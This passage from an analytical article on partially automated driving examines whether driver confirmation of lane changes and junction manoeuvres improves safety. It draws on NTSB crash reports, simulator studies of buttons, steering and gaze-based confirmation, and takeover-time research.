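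Rare errors are also harder to see, even for someone who is looking for them. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), cites two laboratory studies of hazard detection. Wolfe and colleagues showed people very short clips of driving scenes, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 250 milliseconds of video to detect hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, and older ones about 450. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe put a hazard in only 1 per cent of the scenes, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials.

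That figure should not be applied directly to lane changes, because the participants watched brief clips in a laboratory, while a driver can look for several seconds, look again, and has a strong motive to avoid a collision. The direction of the effect is still a problem for confirmation. A good system would make unsafe proposals much less often than one time in a hundred, so drivers would get less practice at refusing them as the software improved.

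Experience may not correct the habit of approving without looking, because most bad approvals have no consequences for the driver. When one of the cars in the Nashville tests cut in sharply, the driver behind braked and nothing else happened. Someone who had approved that lane change without looking might never have known it was a mistake.

Most of these weaknesses also affect a driver whose car changes lane without asking. That driver has just as little time, is just as used to the car deciding well, and has to notice the problem after the car has announced the change or begun to move. But if the car has to ask first, an unsafe lane change does not happen when the driver fails to answer.

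### Crashes with no proposal to refuse

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in its lane. BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, was on, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph and pushed it into a Toyota. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

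On the evidence the NTSB presents, BlueCruise had not proposed a manoeuvre in either case. On these cars it kept the lane, held a set speed, adjusted the distance to the vehicle ahead, braked for certain obstacles and monitored the driver. The NTSB does not list lane changes among the system's functions. Each car was continuing along its lane, so even a rule requiring drivers to confirm every manoeuvre would not have prompted a request for confirmation.

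Ford's design made a missed hazard of this kind likely. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control did not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford chose this to keep the car from braking suddenly for signs and bridges that it had mistaken for stopped vehicles. The owner's manual did not mention the limit. The car then had to rely on automatic emergency braking, which required high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary vehicle at such speeds at night.

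The Philadelphia data suggest that the car could not have prompted the driver about its uncertain detection in time. The sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before the impact, at a distance of 15 metres, and gave the detection a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five. Emergency braking required a five. The same sensors and software produce the car's proposals and the rest of its driving, so a hazard they do not recognise will usually trigger neither braking nor a prompt. The San Antonio car did not save the corresponding data, so it is not known what its sensors detected.

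According to the NTSB, both drivers would have had enough time to respond if they had been paying attention. In San Antonio, the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and another motorist had just avoided it by changing lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and finally 0.2 seconds. The driver monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout because a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted its five-second timer.

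The warnings before the crash bear on the claim that a confirmation keeps drivers watching. The car had twice warned the driver to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second warning, the Honda was already in view, roughly 270 metres ahead. He must have looked up briefly, since the warnings did not escalate, and then he went back to the screen. The case shows how short the effect of a prompt can be, although a request to confirm a lane change is different from a warning and one driver proves little about others. A driver who checks the mirrors to confirm a lane change may be looking at a map ten seconds later.

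A prompt can also take the driver's eyes off the road. The NTSB describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared just as drivers looked up from a task inside the car, leaving them about 2.5 seconds before a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions, while after glances of more than 1.6 seconds they took 2 seconds and collided more often. The participants were driving manually and the task was not a lane-change proposal, but reading a proposal on a low screen could have a similar effect, particularly if it appears as the car closes on slower traffic.

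In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds, but a photograph from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car, the system classed his gaze as on the road whenever he looked at the phone. The Philadelphia driver's failure to respond can't be attributed to automation alone, because the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and the car was travelling 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

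The NTSB published its final report on both crashes on 31 March 2026. It attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash to impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction caused by overreliance and misuse. The agency defines overreliance as using an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations for which it is not designed, and notes that some researchers call this automation bias. The term therefore covers two different failures. A driver may accept a bad proposal because the car made it, or may assume the road is clear because the car has not reacted to anything.

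Ford replied, in a CNN report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." This is compatible with the NTSB's findings. A Level 2 system can work as its makers intended and still not react to a stopped car, because its design leaves that hazard to the driver.

Earlier investigations show the same pattern. In Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Teslas using Autopilot drove into lorries crossing the road. The Williston crash happened two years before Tesla's cars began to propose lane changes, so confirmation could not have played a part in it. The driver in the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB found inattention or distraction caused by overreliance among the probable causes of every Level 2 crash it had investigated before the two Ford crashes. However,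 it investigates only selected crashes, so these cases show how missed hazards lead to deaths but not how often drivers handle hazards successfully.

The 2026 report makes six new recommendations, none of which is for carmakers to have drivers confirm manoeuvres. One is for the US Department of Transportation to produce guidelines that promote "driver engagement by design", which could include confirmation. The others cover crash recording and reporting, better driver monitoring, and changes to BlueCruise that would keep emergency braking on at all times and reduce how far the car can exceed the speed limit.

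Automatic braking that works at higher speeds would reduce the harm without relying on the driver's attention. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph and to start braking for one at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In a study of rear-end collisions cited by the NTSB, this difference in impact speed reduced the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

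### An invented example

A confirmation may reduce the harm from unsafe proposals and at the same time increase or reduce the harm from missed hazards. A simple formula puts the two effects together. The expected number of failures a year that nobody handles in time is

*N* *q* (1 − *d*) + *H* (1 − *t*)

Here *N* is the number of manoeuvres the system selects in a year and *q* is the share of them that are unsafe. The driver has a chance *d* of stopping an unsafe one, whether by refusing it, leaving it unanswered or cancelling it. *H* is the number of failures a year that involve no proposal, such as an undetected obstacle, and *t* is the chance that the driver takes over in time when one occurs.

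The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a car selects 1,000 manoeuvres a year, one of which is unsafe, and that it also misses two hazards a year.

| Invented case | *d* | *t* | Unsafe manoeuvres that go ahead | Missed hazards not handled in time | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Careful confirmation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
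| Habitual approval with less monitoring | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.54 |

With careful confirmation, the driver has an unhandled failure about once in four years instead of once in two. Most of the improvement (0.20 of the 0.24) comes from stopping unsafe manoeuvres, and the rest from slightly better monitoring. Habitual approval stops no more unsafe manoeuvres than automatic execution does, and *d* is still 0.70. Because this driver also watches the road a little less, perhaps believing the car will ask when something needs attention, the total is slightly worse than if the car had not asked.

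A small loss of monitoring can cancel a larger gain in refusals. This example has twice as many missed hazards as unsafe proposals, so *d* must rise two percentage points to offset each point that *t* falls. If *t* falls from 0.90 to 0.88, *d* must rise from 0.70 to 0.74 for confirmation to match automatic execution.

If the software improved until only one proposal in 10,000 was unsafe, and everything else stayed the same, the totals would be 0.23 for automatic execution, 0.17 for careful confirmation and 0.27 for habitual approval. These totals depend almost entirely on monitoring. At a *t* of 0.88, even a driver who stopped every unsafe proposal would have 0.24 unhandled failures a year, slightly more than the total for automatic execution. And *d* would probably not stay the same, because people often overlook rare targets. The case for confirmation as a check on proposals is therefore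 strongest when the system makes bad ones fairly often, and it weakens as the system improves, unless confirming also makes the driver watch the road better between proposals.

The formula counts every failure equally, although a sharp lane change that makes another driver brake is far less serious than hitting a stopped car at 120 km/h. Giving such collisions more weight would make *t* matter even more. The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of refusing or missing good proposals, and it assumes that *N* and *H* are the same under each design. Finally, it treats *t* as a single number, but a timely takeover requires the driver both to notice the hazard and to respond, and some drivers watch a hazard and still do not act.

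Real values are hard to obtain. US carmakers must report certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of Level 2 use, but the NTSB concluded that the resulting database is probably incomplete. Between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla submitted 2,439 reports, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine other carmakers submitted fewer than ten each. The NTSB suspects that much of the gap comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit the information, whereas Ford heard of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash from the investigators. Even a complete database would give only a lower limit for *H*, because it would omit the failures that a driver handled in time.

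## Buttons, pedals, steering and gaze as ways to confirm

A driver who confirms a manoeuvre must check the traffic and respond to the car's request within a few seconds, and these tasks can interfere with each other. To press a button on a central touchscreen, a driver may look down and take a hand off the wheel when they should be checking the mirror. They can find the indicator stalk by feel, but they can also push it without checking the traffic first. In their 2026 preprint *Shift the gaze*, Illgner, Miličić and Baumann describe these two tasks as a dual demand on the driver and argue for combining them in one natural action.

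The choice of input also affects how easily a driver can approve a manoeuvre by mistake and how quickly they can withdraw the approval. Most of the direct comparisons come from Ulm University in Germany. Those studies all used driving simulators and share a co-author, Martin Baumann, so the results have little independent confirmation.

### Clicking a button or holding it down

On a two-lane country road, a slower vehicle ahead may block an automated car's sensors until the car has pulled out far enough to overtake. The driver may have a better view, especially on a bend or a slope. The Ulm researchers simulated a car that offers to overtake, leaves the driver to judge whether the oncoming lane is free, and then does the steering. The motorway systems on sale check for a gap before they propose a lane change, whereas this car needs the driver to check for oncoming traffic because its sensors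 can't yet detect it.

Walch, Mühl and colleagues (2018), in *Click or Hold*, compared two ways of approving an overtaking manoeuvre on a touchscreen. In the click version, one tap started the manoeuvre and turned the button into a cancel button. In the hold version, the driver kept a finger on the button until the car had reached the oncoming lane, and lifting the finger cancelled the manoeuvre. The researchers thought holding might keep drivers involved for longer and let them cancel faster.

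Sixteen people tried both the click and hold versions. They rated clicking higher for usability, at 92 out of 100 against 85 for holding, and reported about the same mental workload with each. With either version, 14 of the 16 said they would not have preferred to overtake by hand. These ratings came from drives in which nothing was approaching when the car offered to overtake, so a driver who approved at once never had to correct a mistake.

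*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019) reported what drivers did when there was oncoming traffic. The experiment in the 2018 paper had ended with a similar test, which was left for later analysis, so the two samples may overlap. The 32 participants came from the university and were 24 years old on average. While the car drove itself at 100 km/h, they did a memory task on the touchscreen, deciding whether each letter matched one shown shortly before. When the car caught up with a vehicle doing 70 km/h, it followed 18 metres behind and replaced the task with an offer to overtake. Each driver first received 12 such offers with no oncoming traffic, and took about 2.5 seconds on average to approve.

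In the next drive, a car approached without warning in the oncoming lane at 100 km/h. It was about 246 metres away when the offer appeared, so at the two cars' speeds it would pass a little over five seconds later. A driver who approved after the usual 2.5 seconds would start a lane change lasting two to three seconds and reach the oncoming lane at about the same time as the other car.

Only eight of the 32 drivers waited for it to pass. The other 24 approved at least once while it was still approaching.

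| Result with an oncoming car | Click (16 drivers) | Hold (16 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waited until it had passed | 4 | 4 |
| Driver approved too early, then cancelled in time | 1 | 3 |
| System had to cancel at least once | 11 | 9 |
| Median time before drivers cancelled | 2.04 seconds (3 cases) | 0.12 seconds (5 cases) |
| Median distance to the oncoming car when they did | 92 metres | 164 metres |

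Holding the button did not make drivers noticeably more careful about approving. The system had to step in on 69 per cent of the click drives and 56 per cent of the hold drives, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 16. But drivers who cancelled their own mistakes did so much sooner when they only had to let go, and Walch and colleagues recommend the hold version for that reason. One driver lifted his finger by reflex when the oncoming car startled him, and he thought a second click would have occurred to him far too late.

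The evidence for this speed advantage is eight cancellations, and a median of 0.12 seconds is suspiciously short, since people normally need longer to react to something they have just seen. The researchers had already discarded four other cancellations in the hold version, at around 0.15 seconds, because no car was coming and the touchscreen had probably lost contact with the finger. The same may have happened in some of the five they kept, or the drivers may have noticed the oncoming car as they pressed. On a real road, a pothole could also shake a finger loose. The researchers suggest ignoring very short releases, although this would lose some of the time that holding saves.

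Several features of the experiment encouraged mistakes. The researchers had chosen the short following distance to restrict the driver's view, and several participants complained about it. Twelve offers in a row had been safe to accept. Some drivers may have approved to see round the vehicle ahead, knowing that the car would pull back if necessary. One participant reported trying this, and six drivers using the click version made the system cancel twice. Approving a manoeuvre to get a better view would be a dangerous habit in a real car. In the simulator, the oncoming vehicle was sometimes very close when the system stepped in, in one case less than half a metre away.

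Another vehicle was following the participants' car, so they also had to check behind them. When there was oncoming traffic, only six of the 27 drivers with usable eye-tracking data looked in the rear-view mirror before giving their first answer. Drivers looked in it for longer, though still briefly, when the road ahead was clear. The type of button made no measurable difference to where they looked. Walch and colleagues therefore recommend that the car monitor the driver's gaze and reject an approval from someone who has not checked the traffic.

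### A touchscreen against the wheel and indicator

In *Should I stay or Should I go?*, Pichen, Figalová and Baumann (2022) tested whether familiar controls would leave drivers' eyes free for the road. Their 27 participants, whose average age was 25, used the same kind of automated car on a similar country road and met a slow van 18 times. They could move the car sideways within the lane to look past the van before answering. In half the trials, they did this with a slider on a central touchscreen and approved overtaking with a button beside it. In the other half, they used the steering wheel to move sideways and the indicator to approve.

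| Measure | Touchscreen | Wheel and indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the oncoming road before approving | 76.8% | 97.1% |
| Average time to approve | 14.3 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Usability score out of 100 | 80.3 | 87.7 |

Multiplying the average shares and times gives an estimate of about 3.3 seconds spent looking away from the oncoming road with the touchscreen, and 0.2 seconds with the wheel and indicator. Participants described the touchscreen as visually demanding and disliked taking their eyes off the street. At 100 km/h an oncoming car covers more than 90 metres in 3.3 seconds, so a driver who looked away for that long in a single glance would press the button with out-of-date information. Drivers probably split the time between several glances, which would be less risky.

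The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the approval button, because drivers used the sideways movement in 83 per cent of trials, and setting a slider on a flat screen takes more looking than pressing a large button. Drivers in the 2019 experiment by Walch and colleagues also approved on a touchscreen, but they hardly looked at it once the offer appeared. After the easier memory task, the typical driver did not fixate on it at all before answering. They had just been tapping on the same screen, and a single button had replaced the task. A touchscreen may therefore draw the driver's eyes from the road mainly when the driver has to find a small target or adjust something.

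Drivers can also spend a high share of their time looking at the oncoming road without making a full check. If they spent only 0.2 seconds looking elsewhere, most can't have looked properly in the mirrors. In the touchscreen trials, some of the glances away from the road may have gone to the mirrors rather than the screen. Because those trials took twice as long, drivers also spent more total time looking at the oncoming road, about 11 seconds compared with just under seven.

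Pichen and colleagues recorded more than 470 accepted offers, five of which led to a collision or forced the oncoming vehicle to slow down. They did not report how many of the five happened with each set of controls, so it isn't known whether drivers made fewer mistakes with the controls that had better gaze figures.

Nineteen of the 27 participants preferred the wheel and indicator overall, but 15 preferred the touchscreen button for the approval itself. Some found the button easier to press, and others said that the indicator already had a different function. Drivers would make the same movement to approve an offer as to signal to other traffic, so the car couldn't tell from the movement alone which one they meant.

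*Can't Take My Eyes off You* (Pichen, Figalová and Baumann, 2023), a later study by the same three researchers, compared confirming on a touchscreen with actions drivers already know, such as steering during the lane change. According to Illgner and colleagues, drivers monitored less when they confirmed on the touchscreen. Steering also keeps the driver's hands on the wheel and gives the driver back some physical control.

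However, drivers may not make their usual checks even when they confirm a manoeuvre with a familiar control. *Visual Attention Patterns in Automated and Manual Lane Change Maneuvers* (Noonan, Gershon and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,473 lane changes from everyday motorway driving, some made by hand and some by a Tesla at the driver's prompting. Drivers glanced more at the adjacent lanes and over their shoulder when they changed lanes by hand. Super Cruise drivers checked in nearly every automated lane change, but they may still have looked less often than they would in manual driving.

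### Starting the manoeuvre when the driver has looked

A car with a camera facing the driver could start the manoeuvre once the driver has looked in the right places, without a button press. BMW's motorway system already accepts a glance in the mirror as confirmation of a lane change. Illgner and colleagues, two of whom work for BMW, tested a related idea for roundabouts and junctions.

Manual drivers entering a roundabout look at the approaching traffic first, then shift their gaze to their intended path at about the moment they accelerate. The researchers asked whether drivers make the same shift when a Level 2 car does the driving. If they do, the shift might serve as a confirmation because, unlike a glance in the mirror, it comes when the driver has finished checking and intends to go.

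Their experiment used a two-by-two design in which 124 participants each drove one of four versions of the car in a moving simulator. Two versions required explicit confirmation with the accelerator or a steering-wheel button. The other two were attention-based and set off when the road seemed clear and the driver had looked in the required directions, such as to the left and straight ahead at a roundabout. Within each pair, braking switched the automation off in one version and left it on in the other.

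Participants drove for about 50 minutes from a small town along a country road to a city and back. The car needed confirmation at give-way signs, at roundabouts, and at traffic lights where it had stopped on red. A message on a display along the bottom of the windscreen prompted drivers to confirm, so they did not have to look down at the centre of the dashboard. In the explicit versions, the car stopped at the line if the driver did not confirm. In the attention-based versions, it stopped if the driver had not made the required glances, unless they pressed the accelerator.

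An experimenter, rather than software, watched for those glances and started the manoeuvre according to a fixed protocol, sometimes withholding it on purpose to imitate a system that had misread the driver's gaze. The results therefore describe how people behave with a car that usually recognises their glances correctly. A camera might be less reliable in poor light or when the driver wears sunglasses.

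The gaze data come from 54 participants, all in versions where braking did not switch the system off, and cover only the outward half of the trip. Over the four seconds before and after each confirmation, drivers in the attention-based version looked along the planned path 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 44.8 per cent for explicit confirmation, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, gaze moved towards the path at a similar rate as the manoeuvre began. The shift seen in manual driving therefore also occurs when the driver is only supervising, whether or not they have to press anything.

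The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that the attention-based drivers were more careful. A driver about to enter a roundabout should spend part of those four seconds looking at traffic coming from the left, which counts as looking away from the path. The moment of confirmation also differed between the groups. The experimenter started the car only after the driver had finished the required glances, when their eyes may already have returned to the path, whereas drivers who confirmed for themselves could press the pedal while still watching the last car go by. This difference in timing could produce much of the gap even if both groups were equally attentive.

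Illgner and colleagues also looked at the two seconds around each confirmation. In the attention-based group, 29 of 30 drivers kept their eyes on the path for at least 200 milliseconds, compared with 16 of 21 in the explicit group, a difference that was not significant. Still, a car that required this look before moving would have failed to recognise the intention of about a quarter of the drivers who confirmed by hand.

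At one roundabout, the attention-based car set off although another vehicle had priority. Drivers there did not want to continue, and the share looking along the path fell by about 6.6 percentage points per second as they looked towards the danger. When drivers did want to continue, that share rose by about 6.5 points per second. The researchers conclude that gaze can distinguish drivers who intend to go from those who do not.

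That result is promising, but a car would have to make the distinction before it moves, and the measured period includes the four seconds after the car started moving. A driver whose car pulls out in front of another vehicle will naturally look at that vehicle. Averaged over the whole period, the share of gaze on the path was almost the same whether drivers wanted to continue (57.7 per cent) or not (55.3 per cent). The eye tracker also had a typical error of five degrees, and the analysis used only the horizontal direction of gaze, so it could not establish what a driver was looking at. For example, it could not distinguish a look at a vehicle crossing straight ahead from a look at the path beyond it.

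Busy traffic could make the gaze signal even weaker. Köning, Miličić and Bogenberger (2026), in *Investigating Driver Behavior in Complex Traffic Situations While Driving Partially Automated Vehicles*, observed 20 drivers in real city traffic. As the situation became more complex, the drivers' gaze spread more widely and they made fewer of the fixations that guide a car along its path. The changes were small, but they suggest that a system that requires a clear look along the path might take longest to respond in the most complex traffic. The Ulm experiment did not test a car that starts in response to the gaze shift itself, which Illgner and colleagues name as the next thing to test.

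### When the car sets off at the wrong moment

The two types of confirmation have different consequences when the car or the driver makes a mistake. The versions in the Ulm experiment worked as follows at a roundabout.

| Situation | Explicit confirmation | Attention-based start |
|---|---|---|
| Driver has looked and the road is clear | Car waits for the pedal or button | Car enters |
| Driver has looked, but the car overlooks a vehicle with priority | Car waits, and the driver can withhold confirmation | Car enters unless the driver brakes |
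| Driver has not looked | Car stops unless the driver confirms anyway | Car stops unless the driver presses the accelerator |

The second row shows the main risk of doing without a button. An attentive driver sees the approaching vehicle, but the glances that reveal it also confirm the manoeuvre, so the driver has to brake. The attention-based start works better when the driver forgets to look, because the camera must detect the driver's eye movements before the car goes, whereas a driver can press a button out of habit.

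The experimenters programmed two errors of the kind in the second row into the attention-based versions only, one at a roundabout and one at a give-way sign. Every driver intervened both times. The explicit groups had no priority violations because the car was designed not to set off without the driver's input, so this result does not show that these drivers judged the traffic better.

The perfect record is encouraging but limited evidence of safety. If the groups were of similar size, about 60 drivers met each error. With no failures among 60 people, the true failure rate could still be up to about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The car also made ten errors in 50 minutes: the two priority errors, three misread red lights, one misread green light and four steering failures. The experimenters had told participants to be ready to intervene, and the frequent errors gave them more reason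 to be ready than a reliable car would. The simulator would have braked in an emergency if a participant had not.

All the participants worked for BMW, though not on automated driving, and had experience with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Illgner and colleagues wanted to avoid the behaviour of people using such systems for the first time, so the result may not apply to new users. The experiment also doesn't help a designer choose between a pedal and a button, because it treated the two as a single condition.

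In the country-road experiment by Walch and colleagues, by contrast, three-quarters of drivers gave an explicit approval that they should have withheld. They had been busy with another task, could see little of the road and knew that the car would correct them. The drivers in the later experiment supervised the car throughout and could see the junction. Explicit confirmation protects an attentive driver from a car that would otherwise go when it should not, but it offers much less protection when the driver wants to go too soon.

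### Braking without switching the system off

In most Level 2 cars, touching the brake switches off the automation, and the driver has to turn it on again. This discourages light, early braking. A driver who sees a pedestrian standing near a crossing may wait to see whether the pedestrian steps out, rather than slow down a little and lose the automation. If the automation stays on during braking, the driver can slow the car and then let the automation carry on. Researchers call this fully shared longitudinal control, because the driver and the automation can both adjust the speed.

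Illgner and colleagues measured how often drivers braked in potentially hazardous situations, where slowing down was sensible but not strictly necessary. Drivers braked in 25.3 per cent of these situations when braking left the system on and in 16.5 per cent when it switched the system off, a significant difference. The type of confirmation had no significant main effect on braking.

The preprint's summary states that the attention-based system "especially benefits" from this kind of braking, but the reported statistics do not support the comparison with explicit confirmation. Braking in the attention-based groups rose significantly, from 12.9 to 24.6 per cent. A greater benefit for these groups would require an interaction between the type of confirmation and the type of braking, and the test for one was not significant (*p* = 0.31). If the groups were about equal in size, the published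 averages imply that braking in the explicit groups also rose, from roughly 20 to 26 per cent. This increase is smaller, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

More frequent braking is a sign that drivers are anticipating trouble. However, the pedestrians at the crossings never stepped into the road, so the experiment did not test whether the extra braking would have prevented a collision. Unnecessary braking can also surprise the driver behind.

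Other work by the same researchers supports the basic effect. Illgner and colleagues report that drivers in their 2024 experiment braked earlier and more often when braking left the system on. They also cite a 2026 preprint by Köning, Santos and others, *Driver Engagement and Fully Shared Longitudinal Control*, which found more frequent braking in real partially automated cars. In their separate study of 20 drivers in city traffic, Köning and colleagues found that drivers braked more often but less hard as traffic became more complex. A system that switches off at the first touch of the brake makes such frequent, gentle corrections inconvenient.

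Designers also choose whether partial automation stays on when the driver steers. Montgomery, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2025) surveyed 1,260 owners of Teslas and of GM, Ford and Nissan vehicles with partial automation. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while the Tesla and GM systems did not. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that owners of the cars that allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The owners were reporting what they would do, and they had chosen different brands, so the steering design may not explain the whole difference.

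In a recommend-only car, shared braking and steering could let the driver act at any time, even when the car has not proposed anything, which a confirmation does not allow. They also return a little of the physical control whose loss, according to some early evidence, made it harder for people to recover from a failure. Counting brake presses can't show whether drivers who make these small corrections respond better in an emergency.

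### What drivers prefer

Illgner and colleagues report that an earlier study by the same team, published in 2025, found that drivers preferred the car to carry out a manoeuvre when they were attentive, without requiring explicit confirmation. Having to confirm may be tiresome for a driver who has already looked left, seen that the roundabout is empty and is ready to go.

The larger experiment in 2026 found a weaker preference. Acceptance, trust and mental workload did not differ significantly between explicit and attention-based confirmation. Participants rated the attention-based car higher for hedonic quality, roughly how interesting and enjoyable a product is to use. Almost all of that advantage came from the versions in which braking switched the system off, where attention-based confirmation scored 1.45 and explicit confirmation 0.87. When drivers could brake without switching the system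 off, the scores were 1.18 and 1.17. Across the groups, trust fell from 4.37 to 3.66 during the drive, which is reasonable given that the car made eight to ten mistakes in 50 minutes.

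## Takeovers after a drive with confirmed manoeuvres

A driver who has confirmed lane changes throughout a journey may suddenly have to brake for a crash that the car can't handle. If confirming has kept the driver aware of the traffic, this takeover should go better than one after a journey in which the car changed lanes by itself. *Keeping the driver in the loop through semi-automated or manual lane changes* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) reports the most direct test, with mixed results. In an emergency, drivers touched the brake later after confirming their lane changes than after changing lanes by hand, but they reached their hardest braking sooner than after a ride with automatic lane changes.

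### From the warning to control of the car

Suppose a Level 3 driver is reading a phone when the car detects a crash ahead and sounds a takeover request. The driver has to look up, put the phone down, and get their hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake. They also have to work out what is happening, choose whether to brake or steer, and then do it by the right amount. These steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the hazard.

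Researchers usually time a takeover from the request, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first input. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments at Level 2 or above, with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times for the 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants in one experiment braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average, while those given a 60-second countdown in another took almost 20 seconds.

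Much of this range comes from the circumstances. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments and averaged the differences.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | +0.29 seconds |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 seconds |
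| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 seconds |

The effect of repetition matters when comparing confirmed and manual lane changes, because drivers who switch off the automation and change lane by hand practise the movements of a takeover each time, while those who confirm with a glance do not. Hand position also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the warning. A car that makes drivers hold the wheel while they confirm removes the need for that movement only for as long as their hands stay on the wheel.

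Across conditions, drivers took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Part of the difference remained when Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to hold other factors constant. For an urgent takeover with an audible warning and a visual side task, the model gave 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at the higher levels.

Average takeover times hide the drivers most at risk. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, notes that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, drivers had ten seconds to take over, and their times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds with a median of 3.5. Traffic also slowed takeovers in another experiment, where young drivers with no side task took 2.58 seconds with few vehicles around them and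 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The averages in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues also leave out participants who never responded.

Takeover times measured in simulators may not apply to real roads, and nearly all of the 129 experiments used simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded in real cars, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis.

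### Why a fast first reaction is not enough

Most of these experiments stop timing the takeover when the driver turns the wheel by about two degrees or presses the brake by a tenth of its travel. A driver can do either before understanding what is ahead. Liang and colleagues report that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes from one scenario to another, perhaps because much of the movement is a reflex. The time they need to work out what to do varies far more.

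A short takeover time can be a sign that the driver was rushed. In an experiment by Gold and others that Liang and colleagues list, drivers made their first input after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had a five-second time budget and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. The faster drivers had less time to understand the situation, and the review associates tight budgets with overreaction and poorer driving. Drivers with time to spare use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their position in the seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself.

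Drivers also need time after the first input. Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten experiments. The average takeover took 2.65 seconds, which left six seconds to complete the manoeuvre. This estimate is rough because each team could only recommend a budget from the few it had tested, but it suggests that drivers spend most of a comfortable time budget controlling the car after taking over.

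Steering is particularly hard to resume. In manual driving, people look where they want to go and their hands follow, but this coordination lapses while the car steers. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites an experiment by Navarro and others in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who took over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and came closer to a collision than in manual driving. If confirming manoeuvres helps at this stage, it would improve how people brake and steer, which a measure of first reactions could miss.

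### Four lane changes and an emergency

Dillmann and colleagues measured both. They recruited 87 BMW employees who did not work on vehicle automation and had each driven at least 70,000 km. Simulator faults reduced the sample to 85 drivers, aged 21 to 61.

Each participant took the same motorway ride three times in a moving simulator. The ride lasted about 12.5 minutes, and the car drove itself at Level 3, at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane. Participants could play a trivia quiz on a tablet above the centre console whenever they liked. Each ride included four lane changes, three to overtake a vehicle doing 80 km/h and one to follow the route at an interchange. When the car was 90 metres behind a slower vehicle, it gave a sound and a message. The next lane was always free.

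What happened next depended on the ride:

- *Automatic:* the message announced the lane change and the car carried it out.
- *Proposed and confirmed:* the message offered a lane change, which the driver accepted by putting their hands on the wheel and pressing the indicator. The car then dropped to Level 2 and changed lane while the driver supervised with their hands on the wheel. After overtaking, it prompted the driver to return to the right-hand lane and switch Level 3 back on.
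- *Manual:* the message told the driver that a lane change was possible. The driver switched off the automation with a button or the brake, overtook by hand, returned to the right-hand lane and switched the automation on again.

Near the end of each ride, a vehicle 108 metres ahead braked hard because of a crash in front of it. The participant's car was travelling at 27 m/s (97 km/h) and would have hit the braking vehicle in 4.7 seconds. The participant's car sounded an urgent alarm, flashed red lights in the steering wheel and switched the automation off. The participant then had to brake or change lane to avoid a collision.

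Participants braked in 134 of the 214 usable emergencies and steered round the obstacle in the other 80. The type of lane change earlier in the ride had no measurable effect on this choice.

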